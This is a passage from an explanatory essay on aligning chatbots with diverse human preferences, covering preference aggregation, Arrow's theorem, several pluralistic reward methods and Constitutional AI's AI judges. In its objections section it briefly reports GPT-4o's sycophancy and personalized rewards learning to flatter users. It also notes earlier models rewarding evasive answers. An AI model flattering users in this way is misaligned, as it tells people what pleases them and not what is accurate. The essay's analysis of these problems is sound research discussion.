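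More labels wouldn't help if each person makes only one comparison. If everyone in a population valued the secular reply 0.025 more than the religious one, the secular reply would also win 53 percent of the time, and for that population it would actually be the better choice. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this problem arises even with two annotators and two replies. With unlimited comparisons, any method's estimate of the average worth can still be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

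Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, which is the average worth of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained one, in the worst case. For the two condolences, the ratio is 0.40/0.24, or 1.67. Without limits on how far the policy may move from the starting model, they prove that:

- any method that sees one comparison per person has a distortion of at least about η/2 (at η = 5, the exact bound is 2.5, so in the worst case users get only 40 percent of the possible benefit);
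- standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about η when η is large, and at most a multiple of η².

When developers limit how far the policy may move, as they do in practice, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with η, and it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two replies in each comparison independently. A method that trains directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward model, stays at about η/2 in both settings. Some of the loss therefore comes from asking people only for comparisons, and the rest from fitting a single score.

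Even so, inconsistent answers make the problem milder. In older voting theory, people always pick the option they prefer, and the worst case gets worse as the number of options grows. With inconsistent answers it doesn't, because someone who wavers between two replies shows that the difference matters little to them. A developer who uses majority votes to remove this wavering also removes the only evidence in the labels of how strongly people feel.

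These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much benefit ordinary users lose. The calculation also requires treating one unit of benefit to a religious user as equal to one unit to a secular user. Developers who reject such comparisons between people can't use distortion to choose a method, though it remains true that labels omit how strongly people prefer an answer.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't imply

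When the religious reply joined the candidates, the general reply overtook the secular one. A developer might hope to find an aggregation rule that never does this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule can avoid it entirely. Conitzer and colleagues summarize his conditions for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective one:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
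- The collective ranking is complete and free of cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.

Only a dictatorship, in which the collective ranking always follows one person's strict preferences, meets all four conditions. A reward model that scores every reply produces a complete ranking without cycles. If it also respects unanimity and has no dictator, its ranking of two replies must sometimes depend on a third.

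Majority voting seems to avoid this for the condolences, since the secular reply stays ahead with or without the religious one. But Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so any ranking has to override one of these majorities. Three established voting rules give different winners from the same ballots: C under the Borda rule, A under instant runoff, and B under ranked pairs.

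Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out alignment with diverse preferences, or imply that every rule is equally bad. The usual response is to give up the last condition, which leaves many workable rules. The theorem also covers only rankings, so it wouldn't apply if a developer could measure and compare how strongly people feel. It also wouldn't apply if the developer trained separate models for different groups, because then no collective ranking would be needed.

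*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that one election standard, that a majority's first choice must win, has no clear equivalent for a reward model, which scores many responses instead of electing one. The method is therefore not necessarily wrong to score the general condolence above the majority's favorite.

### When a compromise is the right answer

A shared assistant may do best with a reply that nobody minds, even if few people love it. The general condolence is the first choice of 45 annotators and the second choice of the other 55, whereas the secular one is the last choice of 45. If each person's favorite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, always giving the secular reply averages 0.55. The general reply does better if the 55 people who rank it second value it at more than about 0.18. This is a good argument for giving the general reply, the Borda winner, when a chatbot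 knows nothing about the user.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable replies and penalizing polarizing ones. They also report the standard criticism that it can favor bland answers over distinctive ones. If the general reply always wins, the 55 people who wanted concrete suggestions may never get any, even in conversations where the chatbot could have inferred what they wanted.

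The defense also assumes that the candidates include a good compromise. If annotators see only the secular and religious replies, no score can favor a compromise. Some questions may not have a good compromise. For example, if a chatbot is asked to quote a verse containing a slur, blanking out the word may satisfy neither the people who want the full quote nor those who want a refusal.

When annotators agree, the choice of aggregation rule hardly matters. If 95 percent of them prefer the accurate summary to each of the others, it wins under both the Borda and Copeland rules, and training a model hard to maximize the reward score mostly removes errors. Many chatbot requests are like this. Few of InstructGPT's training prompts asked for a moral judgment, for example, so a single score could serve most users well on most requests and still fail some of them badly on the rest.

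## Building a reward that keeps disagreement

The easiest way to protect minority preferences is to keep the single reward model and train the chatbot less hard on its scores. In the example of the three condolences, the secular reply made up a third of the output after training with β = 1, but 7 percent after harder training with β = 5. But gentle training corrects fewer faults, because it keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from.

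Other methods change the reward itself, and the same three replies show how much the choice matters. Of 100 annotators, 55 rank the replies secular, general, religious (the secular-first group), and 45 rank them general, religious, secular (the general-first group). Calculations that need values assume that each annotator's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their last 0.

### Scores with a spread

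A single score can't distinguish a reply that everyone finds tolerable from one that half the annotators love and half dislike. *Distributional Preference Learning* replaces the score with a range of possible scores. In its simpler version, the reward model gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the chance that someone prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

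where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training looks for the means and spreads that make the observed labels most likely. Another version gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed list, so it can represent a reply that people either love or hate. Both versions work on ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them, and add little to the cost of a normal reward model.

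For the condolences, a good fit gives the general reply a mean of 2 and the religious one a mean of −2, each with a spread of 1. The secular reply gets a mean of 12.6 and a spread of 100. The model predicts that 54 percent of people prefer the secular reply to the general one, 56 percent prefer it to the religious one, and nearly everyone prefers the general reply to the religious one. The true figures are 55, 55 and 100 percent, which no set of single scores can match.

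The wide spread in the secular reply's scores shows that people disagree about it, but the developer still has to decide how to handle that disagreement. Training on the means would favor the secular reply, while training on a low percentile would favor the general one, because the 1st percentile is about −0.3 for the general reply and −220 for the secular one. The model also treats the scores of two replies as independent, so it can't learn that the people who put the secular reply last are the ones who put the general reply first.

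The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH data, in which some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could use a low r² as a warning that a dataset mixes different standards, but couldn't tell from r² alone whether the cause is different values, different instructions or careless labeling.

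They also collected prompts meant to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25 percent of the prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32 percent when the researchers used its average score, but 13 percent when they used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 percent either way, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. Measuring the spread therefore reduced these errors only when the researchers used it cautiously. Such caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but for condolences it favors answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

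### Strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model how strongly people express their preferences. Ordinary DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on preference labels, uses one fixed number for how sharply people distinguish between responses. MixDPO treats this number, s, as varying from label to label and learns its distribution during training. The loss for each label is

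−log E_s[σ(s · Δ)]

where Δ measures how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one.

Suppose half the labels have a strength of 0.2 and half have 1.8, for an average of 1. When the model favors one response by 4 points, a label that contradicts it adds 1.9 to the loss, compared with 4.0 at a fixed strength of 1, and pulls the model back only about one-seventh as hard. This weaker pull is useful if the label came from someone who barely cared, but it may leave a determined minority with less influence than under ordinary DPO.

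Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models disagreement about how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not about what quality is. It therefore can't represent the two groups in the example. The secular reply wins 55 percent of the vote against each of the others, so the model would have to score the general and religious replies equally. But everyone prefers the general reply to the religious one.

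In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. On PRISM, a dataset about values, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 51.1 percent of the time with ordinary DPO. It won 59.6 percent of the time with the version of MixDPO that assumes a lognormal distribution of preference strengths, and 62.3 percent with the version that assumes a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's HH data, the lognormal version did slightly better than DPO, but the gamma version won 58.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for DPO. Training took 2 percent longer than DPO with the lognormal version and 10 percent longer with the gamma version.

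MixDPO also raised the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones across the demographic groups in PRISM. This is better evidence for pluralism than the win rates, since GPT-4-Turbo doesn't represent any of those groups. But a method with one ranking for everyone can help a group only to the extent that the group shares that ranking.

### A reward for each person

To give people with opposite preferences what they want, a reward model needs some information about who is asking. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer it from a few of each person's choices:

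1. An encoder reads several labels from one person and produces a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes the person's tastes.
2. The reward model scores each response using both the response and z, so two people can give it different scores.
3. Training improves the model's predictions of the person's other labels, with a penalty if the distribution of z strays too far from a standard one.

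The developer needs several labels from each annotator and a record of which labels came from the same person, but no demographic information. A new user would answer two to eight survey questions.

The system has to ask questions that people answer differently. Asking whether someone prefers the general or the religious condolence reveals nothing, because everyone gives the same answer. Suppose instead that the system asks users to choose between the secular and general replies, and that they answer as their group would 90 percent of the time. If a user picks the general reply, the probability that she belongs to the general-first group rises from 45 to 88 percent, and a second such answer raises it to 98 or 99 percent. Poddar and colleagues developed a method for choosing the most informative questions, which achieved the same performance in simulated control tasks with half as many questions.

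In their language experiments, one simulated user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one. The researchers kept only the comparisons on which the two disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted the choices 49.8 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while the personalized model reached 74.8 percent. With four simulated users, the ordinary model reached 53.5 percent and the personalized one 61.5 percent. Distributional preference learning did no better than the ordinary model in either case, because knowing that people disagree doesn't help predict what a particular person wants.

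Real people are less consistent than these simulated users and agree with one another more often, so the gains could be much smaller. The language experiments tested only reward models. The evidence that personalized rewards can change behavior comes from simulated robots and other agents, which learned to put objects where each user wanted them.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, place responses and people in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, and prefers whichever response is closer to it. To learn these points from limited data, the model describes each person as a weighted mixture of K typical people, or prototypes:

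a_i = w_i1 · p_1 + … + w_iK · p_K

where a_i is person i's ideal point, p_1 to p_K are the prototypes, and the weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1.

One dimension is enough for the condolences, with the secular reply at 0, the general one at 0.5 and the religious one at 1. A prototype at 0 ranks the replies as the secular-first group does, and a prototype at 0.7 ranks them as the general-first group does. Someone who is an equal mixture of the two prototypes has an ideal point of 0.35 and ranks the replies general, secular, religious. Neither group has this ranking, so PAL can describe people who don't fit any prototype.

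For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which takes fewer labels than fitting a separate reward. Before the user has given any labels, it can start from the average of everyone it has seen. Another version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can want religious language in a condolence but not in a recipe. Chen and colleagues report that small networks on top of an existing model's internal features were competitive with larger reward models. They also found that many current datasets contain little disagreement to learn from, because the developers collected them with rigid rubrics that kept annotators from expressing differing opinions.

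Park and colleagues, who also proposed charging annotators for their influence, study several ways to organize such rewards. In their personal version, annotators share learned features of a response but weight them differently. In their clustered version, people in the same cluster share a reward, and the algorithm assigns each annotator to the cluster whose reward best predicts their labels. They also consider pooling the individual rewards into one, with a setting that moves between the average score and the lowest score anyone gives.

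Modeling clusters requires less data from each person, but small groups may still have too little. A cluster with 3 percent of the annotators in Community Alignment would have about 7,000 of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, spread over five countries and many subjects. If the developer merges that cluster with a larger one to get more data, the larger cluster's preferences will again outweigh the smaller one's in the average.

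### Protecting the worst-off group

A shared chatbot might not be able to tell which group a user belongs to. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward for each group but train only one policy, choosing the one that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

max over π of min over u of F_u(π)

Here F_u is the average score that group u's reward gives the policy's responses, minus the usual penalty for drift. The groups don't have to be known in advance, because an expectation-maximization algorithm can find them. It alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward that best explains their labels and refitting each reward to its group.

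Chakraborty and colleagues motivate this with what they call an impossibility result. If a group with distinctive preferences supplies a share w of the labels, then a policy trained on one combined reward falls short of that group's ideal policy by at least

c · d · (1 − w)

where d measures how distinctive the group is, and c depends on the features, the policy and the penalty for drift. For equally distinctive groups, the guaranteed shortfall is 1.8 times as large for one that supplies 10 percent of the labels as for one that supplies half.

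The result is narrower than its name suggests. It applies only to a group that differs from some reference group more than any other group does, so it may not cover people with views in the middle. It also compares the shared policy with one made for a single group. No shared policy can be ideal for groups that want different things, so MaxMin-RLHF changes who bears the loss but doesn't remove it.

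In one experiment with movie reviews, most simulated annotators wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted short answers. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text but did not optimize for brevity. A method that protects the worst-off group is attractive here because text can be both positive and short.

For the condolences they aren't. If the chatbot gives the secular reply with probability p and the general one otherwise, its value is 0.5 + 0.5p for the secular-first group and 1 − p for the general-first group. If we ignore the penalty for drift, the lower of the two values is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, and each group gets 0.67. Always giving the general reply would give a higher average, 0.725, but only 0.5 for the secular-first group.

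The size of the groups doesn't affect this solution. If only one person in 100 belonged to the general-first group, the method would still give the general reply two-thirds of the time, and the average value would be 0.67 instead of the 0.99 from always giving the secular reply. Whether that is fair depends on what the minority would lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, so ordinary RLHF trains it to mention them less. This saves most users a few seconds but could keep others from learning how to afford college. Protecting the worst-off group makes much more sense here than for a minority that merely prefers longer sentences.

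The method also assumes that scores can be compared across groups. Preference labels show only the differences between a group's scores, so adding 0.5 to every score of the general-first group would fit its labels equally well. The group would then appear better off, and the chatbot would give the secular reply two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Developers therefore have to set a common zero and scale before identifying the worst-off group.

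### Several rewards that match the vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1, and aims to match the split among annotators on every pair of responses. It doesn't try to identify groups. If 55 percent of annotators prefer the secular reply to the general one, reward models with a combined 55 percent of the weight should do the same. The error is the average squared gap between the two percentages.

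For the condolences, two reward models are enough to predict every percentage exactly. One has a weight of 0.55 and ranks the replies as the secular-first group does, and the other has a weight of 0.45 and ranks them as the general-first group does. A single reward model that always predicts the majority's choice would have a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20, on the comparison between the secular and general replies.

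Finding a perfect set is computationally infeasible in general, but the researchers prove that a small set can come close. To build one, they add reward models one at a time:

1. They train the first model on the percentage of annotators who preferred each response, not just on the majority's choice.
2. They calculate how far its votes are from the real percentages on each comparison.
3. They train another model to correct those errors, then adjust all the weights.
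4. They repeat this until new models stop helping.

On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models based on Llama 3 matched the splits better than any single reward model that always picks a winner, and the gains tapered off at around six models. This baseline is easier to beat than it may seem, because it treats every comparison as 100–0, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict a 55–45 split by scoring one reply 0.20 higher. The baseline does resemble a chatbot trained hard on a single score, which always produces the winning reply.

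The data must include judgments from several annotators for each comparison, but it needn't identify them. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per comparison, and one of them used scores from AI models instead of people. With only four annotators, chance makes the observed percentages inexact, so for a 55–45 split, even a perfect set of rewards would appear to have an average squared error of 0.06.

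If the votes aren't linked to the people who cast them, nobody can tell whether a reward model represents real people. A model that favors religious replies about both deaths and marriages might combine one group's votes about deaths with another group's votes about marriages. The calibrated models are therefore possible points of view that together reproduce the votes, and the data doesn't justify calling one of them "the religious users' model."

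The developer then trains a chatbot for each reward, which multiplies the training and storage needed. Following Sorensen and colleagues, the system can show answers from all the chatbots, pick one to suit a user's stated preference, or choose one at random according to the weights. Random choice gives the secular condolence 55 percent of the time and the general one 45 percent. The religious reply never appears, because it is nobody's first choice.

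A set of rewards could include an extreme one that nearly everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers worsens the set's match to people's preferences by only a limited amount. But the guarantee is weak where opinion is most divided, because their definition of an outlier depends on how often even the best single reward disagrees with people. On MultiPref, where majorities averaged only 63 percent, hardly any reward could be extreme enough to count as an outlier, so a developer would have to read what each chatbot writes to find the extreme ones.

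### Comparing replies without scoring them

Instead of fitting scores, a developer can train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Nash learning from human feedback uses these predictions to look for a policy that no other policy can beat:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from the policy π to one from its opponent, π′. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drift, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the responses that wins at least half the time against any alternative.

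Suppose majorities prefer A to B by 10 points, B to C by 30 points and C to A by 20 points. In this cycle, the maximal lottery picks A half the time, B one-third of the time and C one-sixth of the time. A, B and C each break even against this mixture.

If one reply instead beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. The secular condolence beats both alternatives by 55 to 45, so Nash learning without a penalty for drift gives it every time, and the general-first group never gets the reply it wants. A method can therefore keep every percentage during training and still ignore 45 percent of people in the replies it gives. If six people changed sides, the general reply would win every time.

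The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the outcome less extreme. Suppose the starting model writes each of the three condolences equally often. With a penalty weight τ of 0.2, the trained chatbot gives the secular reply 44 percent of the time, the general one 45 percent and the religious one 11 percent. With τ = 0.02, it gives the secular reply 90 percent of the time. How often the chatbot gives the reply the minority prefers would therefore depend on a technical setting meant to keep training stable.

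Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning best limits the worst-case loss of benefit. Halpern and colleagues also point out in their 2026 survey that adding exact copies of a reply doesn't change the lottery, although near-copies still can. These properties help a developer who wants to follow majorities reliably, but they don't make the method pluralistic. Nash learning also requires more computation than ordinary RLHF, because each training step has to compare the policy's responses with an opponent's.

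### Choosing whose judgments count

All these methods give people influence according to a formula. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the operator decide who has influence and in what proportion. Its model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label an item. The operator describes a jury, for example by specifying how many members should be women or Black, and the system draws annotators who fit the description and combines their predicted labels. When practitioners composed their own juries to judge whether online comments were toxic, their choices changed 14 percent of the classifications.

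The same approach could supply a reward. With seven jurors from the secular-first group and five from the general-first group, a vote between the secular and general replies would favor the secular one. Replacing two of the secular-first jurors with general-first jurors would reverse the result. The operator could also use different juries for different questions, for example by having speakers of a dialect judge whether a word in a song is a slur.

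Such a system needs annotators' identities, relevant information about them and enough labels from each to predict their other labels. Its main advantage is that the developer has to state whose judgments count, so others can dispute the choice. But the jurors never see the item or agree to decide it. In Coyne's terms, their predicted votes are evidence about what people think and can't have the authority of a real panel.

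### What the same 100 people receive

With the assumed values, the methods produce very different results from identical opinions:

| Method | Secular reply | General reply | Value to the secular-first group | Value to the general-first group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, trained very hard | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Nash learning, no penalty for drift | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
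| Random choice among calibrated rewards | 55% | 45% | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 33% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Personalized, with every user identified correctly | 55% | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The single score does better here than pluralists would expect. It always gives the general reply, which beats the proportional mixture both on average and for the group that does worse. Matching the population's split makes the replies representative overall, but each user receives only one, often one that suits somebody else. This matters less in creative writing, where variety is useful in itself.

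Personalization produces the same overall percentages but gives each reply to the people who want it. It would beat the general reply on average even if the system put users in the wrong group up to about 38 percent of the time. But the errors would hurt the general-first group most, since its misidentified members would get their last choice, while those in the secular-first group would still get their second.

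These results depend on which people the developer treats as a group. The general-first group might contain Catholics, Muslims and people who simply dislike practical advice. Treating them all as one group does no harm when the only options are these three replies, but it does harm when the chatbot has to write an actual prayer. Methods that protect the worst-off group are especially sensitive to the grouping, because a subgroup that the developer hasn't separated can't count as worst off.

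They also depend on comparing how strongly different people feel. Poddar and colleagues found that their personalized rewards had very different scales for different users, so they replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others. For someone who always chooses consistently, this gives the three condolences values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The convenient assumption behind the table is therefore also a practical way to put everyone on the same scale, but it treats a mild irritation and a deep hurt as equal.

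Asking each person more questions can help. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person can't identify that reply, but the survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results showing that two comparisons can, under certain assumptions about people's preferences. It also mentions response times as a possible clue, since people may take longer when they hardly care which reply wins.

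### Objections to personalization

If people like flattery, a reward fitted to their choices will favor it. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed that this can happen even with a reward shared by all users, and a personal reward could adapt to each user's vanity. Someone who always prefers replies that praise his business plan would get more praise, when he may need to hear that the plan will fail. Developers can reduce the risk by personalizing tone, length and religious content while keeping one standard of accuracy for everyone. The line between style and accuracy won't always be clear, since a gentle tone can make bad news easy to miss.

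Personalized chatbots could also isolate people by showing them only what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues give this as one reason to keep a small number of shared rewards rather than one per user. But a user who always picks the same one of four chatbots doesn't hear a wider range of views than someone with a personal model. The limit only ensures that many other people hear the same things. Showing several answers to a question about politics or ethics would reduce isolation more, though it would be tiresome for everyday requests.

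Any system that works with groups risks stereotyping their members. Language models instructed to adopt a viewpoint often produce caricatures of it, which is why Halpern and colleagues train separate rewards instead. Rewards fitted to real choices should be more accurate, but a group's average preference can still be wrong for a particular member. A chatbot that infers a user's tastes from a few answers may also, in effect, guess their religion without asking. Users should be able to see and correct what the system has inferred.

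Finally, some questions need the same answer for everybody. If a chatbot tells some users that an election was fair and others that it was stolen, it misinforms at least one group, and users who see only their own answers can't tell that others were told something different. A rule about which dangerous requests to refuse would be useless if users could change it by expressing different preferences. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population's views. They add that neutral wording can hide biased framing and that frequent refusals make a chatbot less useful.

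When everyone must follow the same rule, a developer who keeps several rewards still eventually has to choose one policy, which will also apply to people who disagree with it. The disagreement is still worth recording because it shows how many people disagree with the rule and whether the developer should reconsider it.

| Situation | Suitable method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
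| The labels may mix different standards, and nobody recorded who gave them | Distribution of scores | Ordinary comparisons | Doesn't show who disagrees or why |
| People share a ranking but differ in how clearly they choose | MixDPO | Ordinary comparisons | Can't represent opposite preferences |
| Users want different tones or styles | Personal or clustered rewards | Several labels from each person | Can flatter, isolate or stereotype users |
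| One shared chatbot could seriously fail a minority | MaxMin-RLHF | Enough labels per person to find the groups, plus a common scale for their scores | The result changes with the groups and the scale |
| The aim is to reproduce a range of opinion | Pairwise calibrated rewards | Several annotators per comparison | A random choice often gives users someone else's favorite |
| The aim is to follow majorities, even when they form a cycle | Nash learning | Accurate predictions for pairs of responses | A narrow majority can take everything |
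| Some people's judgments should count more on a particular question | Jury learning | Annotators' identities, relevant traits and many labels from each | Predicted jurors have no authority to decide |
| Everyone must be subject to the same rule | A decision by an accountable body, then ordinary training to apply it | The body's decision and examples of how to apply it | Some people will be overruled |

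## Replacing human feedback with AI judges and written principles

Methods that preserve disagreement usually need several judgments of each comparison or many judgments from each person. An AI judge can supply almost any number of labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge, usually guided by a written constitution, replaces some or all of the human annotators. The developer has fewer people to recruit and pay, but someone still has to choose the principles and the judge.

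### How constitutional training works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest.

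In the first stage, the model corrects itself:

1. The model answers a prompt. When a user wants to hack into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. An instruction tells it to criticize its answer under one of 16 principles, drawn at random. It writes that hacking the Wi-Fi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer, and it now advises against the hacking.
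4. The system repeats this with newly drawn principles until it has four revisions.
5. The researchers train a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, AI labels take the place of human ones:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge model reads the prompt, both answers and a principle drawn at random from another set of 16. One of these asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
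3. The judge's probability for each answer, say 70 percent for A and 30 for B, becomes the label.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to these labels and to 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
5. They train the chatbot to score highly on that reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

People therefore still supplied about 43 percent of the comparisons.

Crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. Part of that gain came from a change in Anthropic's instructions, which told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Earlier workers, whose labels trained the older models, had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasive answers. The new method also had faults. After too much training, the chatbot began telling people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for."

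### Who writes the principles, and which model applies them

In ordinary RLHF, the choice of annotators decides whose judgments count. Replacing annotators with an AI judge gives that power to whoever writes its principles. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles, made for research, as "fairly ad hoc" and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents behind six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that the documents often leave unclear who decided on a model's objectives.

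An AI judge has preferences of its own. If its developer has trained it on in-house preference data, those preferences enter the labels even without the entrance tests and instructions that shape human annotators. Payment rules that reward honesty can't help, because nobody is hiding an opinion.

How much earlier human feedback the judge passes on depends on how it was trained. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the judge had been trained only to predict text, though the researchers gave it some worked examples. In another version, the judge was the helpful model, which already reflected Anthropic's human feedback, and it reasoned in writing before choosing. A developer who uses its finished chatbot as the judge passes on the results of every earlier round of training.

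### One reading in place of many

Suppose the principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful," and the responses are the secular and the religious reply to the grieving user. People disagree about whether offering a prayer is respectful or presumptuous, so 100 annotators applying the principle might split 60 to 40. An AI judge applies one interpretation to every prompt. If it favors the secular reply at 90 percent, the reward model learns that preference instead of the annotators' split.

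Bai and colleagues found their judge reasonably well calibrated on questions for which Anthropic had fixed the better answer. This means that when the judge gives an answer 70 percent, it is right about 70 percent of the time. The percentage is easy to mistake for the share of people who would agree with the answer, which the test didn't measure.

In the version where the judge reasoned first, the percentages lost even that meaning. The judge nearly always gave percentages close to 0 or 100, which made the trained chatbot extreme, so the researchers moved every label into the range from 40 to 60. As a result, a judge that was certain gave the same label that a public divided 60 to 40 would give.

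Principles can also conflict. When the system draws them at random, each has the same influence on average, so restating a principle in different words gives it more weight. Suppose three of four principles are different wordings of "be harmless" and lead the judge to favor answer A at 80 percent, while the fourth, about respecting the user's beliefs, leads it to favor B at 80 percent. Over many similar prompts, the average label is 65 percent for A. If the developer merges the three wordings into one, the average falls to 50 percent. Many of Anthropic's 16 principles were quite similar. Chalkidis reports that developers rarely say which objective should take priority in a conflict.

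### Whether AI judges favor some groups

An AI judge might also side with the majority group whenever groups disagree. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja et al., 2025) tested this on four datasets in which people had rated how toxic, offensive or polite a text was. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) labeled the same texts under three prompts, producing 75,223 labels to compare with those of individual annotators.

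The annotators' gender, race and education made little difference to how often the models agreed with them. The estimated probabilities that a model would agree with one group rather than another were all between 46 and 55 percent, and the favored group changed with the dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the annotators was a far better predictor of whether a model would agree with them. The more they differed about a text, the less often a model agreed with any one of them.

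That last result is partly arithmetic. A model that sides with the majority agrees with 95 percent of annotators when they split 95 to 5, but when they split 60 to 40 it can't agree with more than 60 percent, however fair it is. Brown and colleagues recognize this and add that texts that divide annotators may be harder to label.

The paper concludes that underrepresenting particular groups isn't a substantial concern when researchers use these models to label data. I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The paper sorted people into broad pairs of groups, such as white and non-white, and didn't examine religion or politics, where a dispute about condolences would show up. All the texts were in English, and developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones.

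An AI judge that favors no group still returns only one label when people disagree. Using several models may not help much, because the three models generally leaned toward the same groups within each dataset, and Zhang and colleagues found similarly uniform values in the writing of 21 models.

### Asking a model to play an annotator

A developer could try to restore the missing variety by telling the judge to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 60-year-old Catholic woman from Ohio. Brown and colleagues review earlier research on such personas. Hu and Collier found in 2024 that personas accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in people's annotations, though adding them to the prompt still made a model's labels more accurate. Gupta and colleagues found that models given personas relied on stereotypes. Bisbee and colleagues found that the political opinions models simulated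 varied much less than those of the real population.

The loss of variety may not show in the totals. Suppose 40 of 100 people are religious. Of these, 28 prefer the religious condolence to the secular one, as do 12 of the 60 secular people, for a total of 40. A model then simulates the same 100 people, with every religious persona picking the religious condolence and every secular persona picking the secular one. The total is still 40, but the simulation is wrong about 24 people. On a prompt where opinion follows religion less closely, its total would be wrong too.

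Brown and colleagues doubt that personas are worth the risk of stereotyping, because the models already agreed with different groups at similar rates. Their argument is about differences between groups, but a persona built from a few demographic facts also misses most of the differences within a group.

### People who check AI suggestions

Many developers prefer to keep people involved by having them review an AI's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much such suggestions influence people's judgments. They recruited 410 annotators to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations with themes. Two hundred excerpts came from New York, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccines, and 200 came from Boston. Five people tagged each excerpt. Some worked alone, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

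On the New York excerpts, a majority of the unaided annotators chose 40 percent of GPT-4's tags. When annotators could see GPT-4's tags, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen displayed them. It rose even when the screen labeled the suggestions as coming from an AI. When the interface highlighted the tags in advance, all five annotators accepted 38 percent of them, compared with 8 percent without help.

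GPT-4's suggested tags changed what the data appeared to show. Annotators who saw them found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while unaided annotators found four. GPT-4 also seemed much better at the task when the researchers graded it against labels that its suggestions had influenced. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false tags and is 1 for perfect work, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

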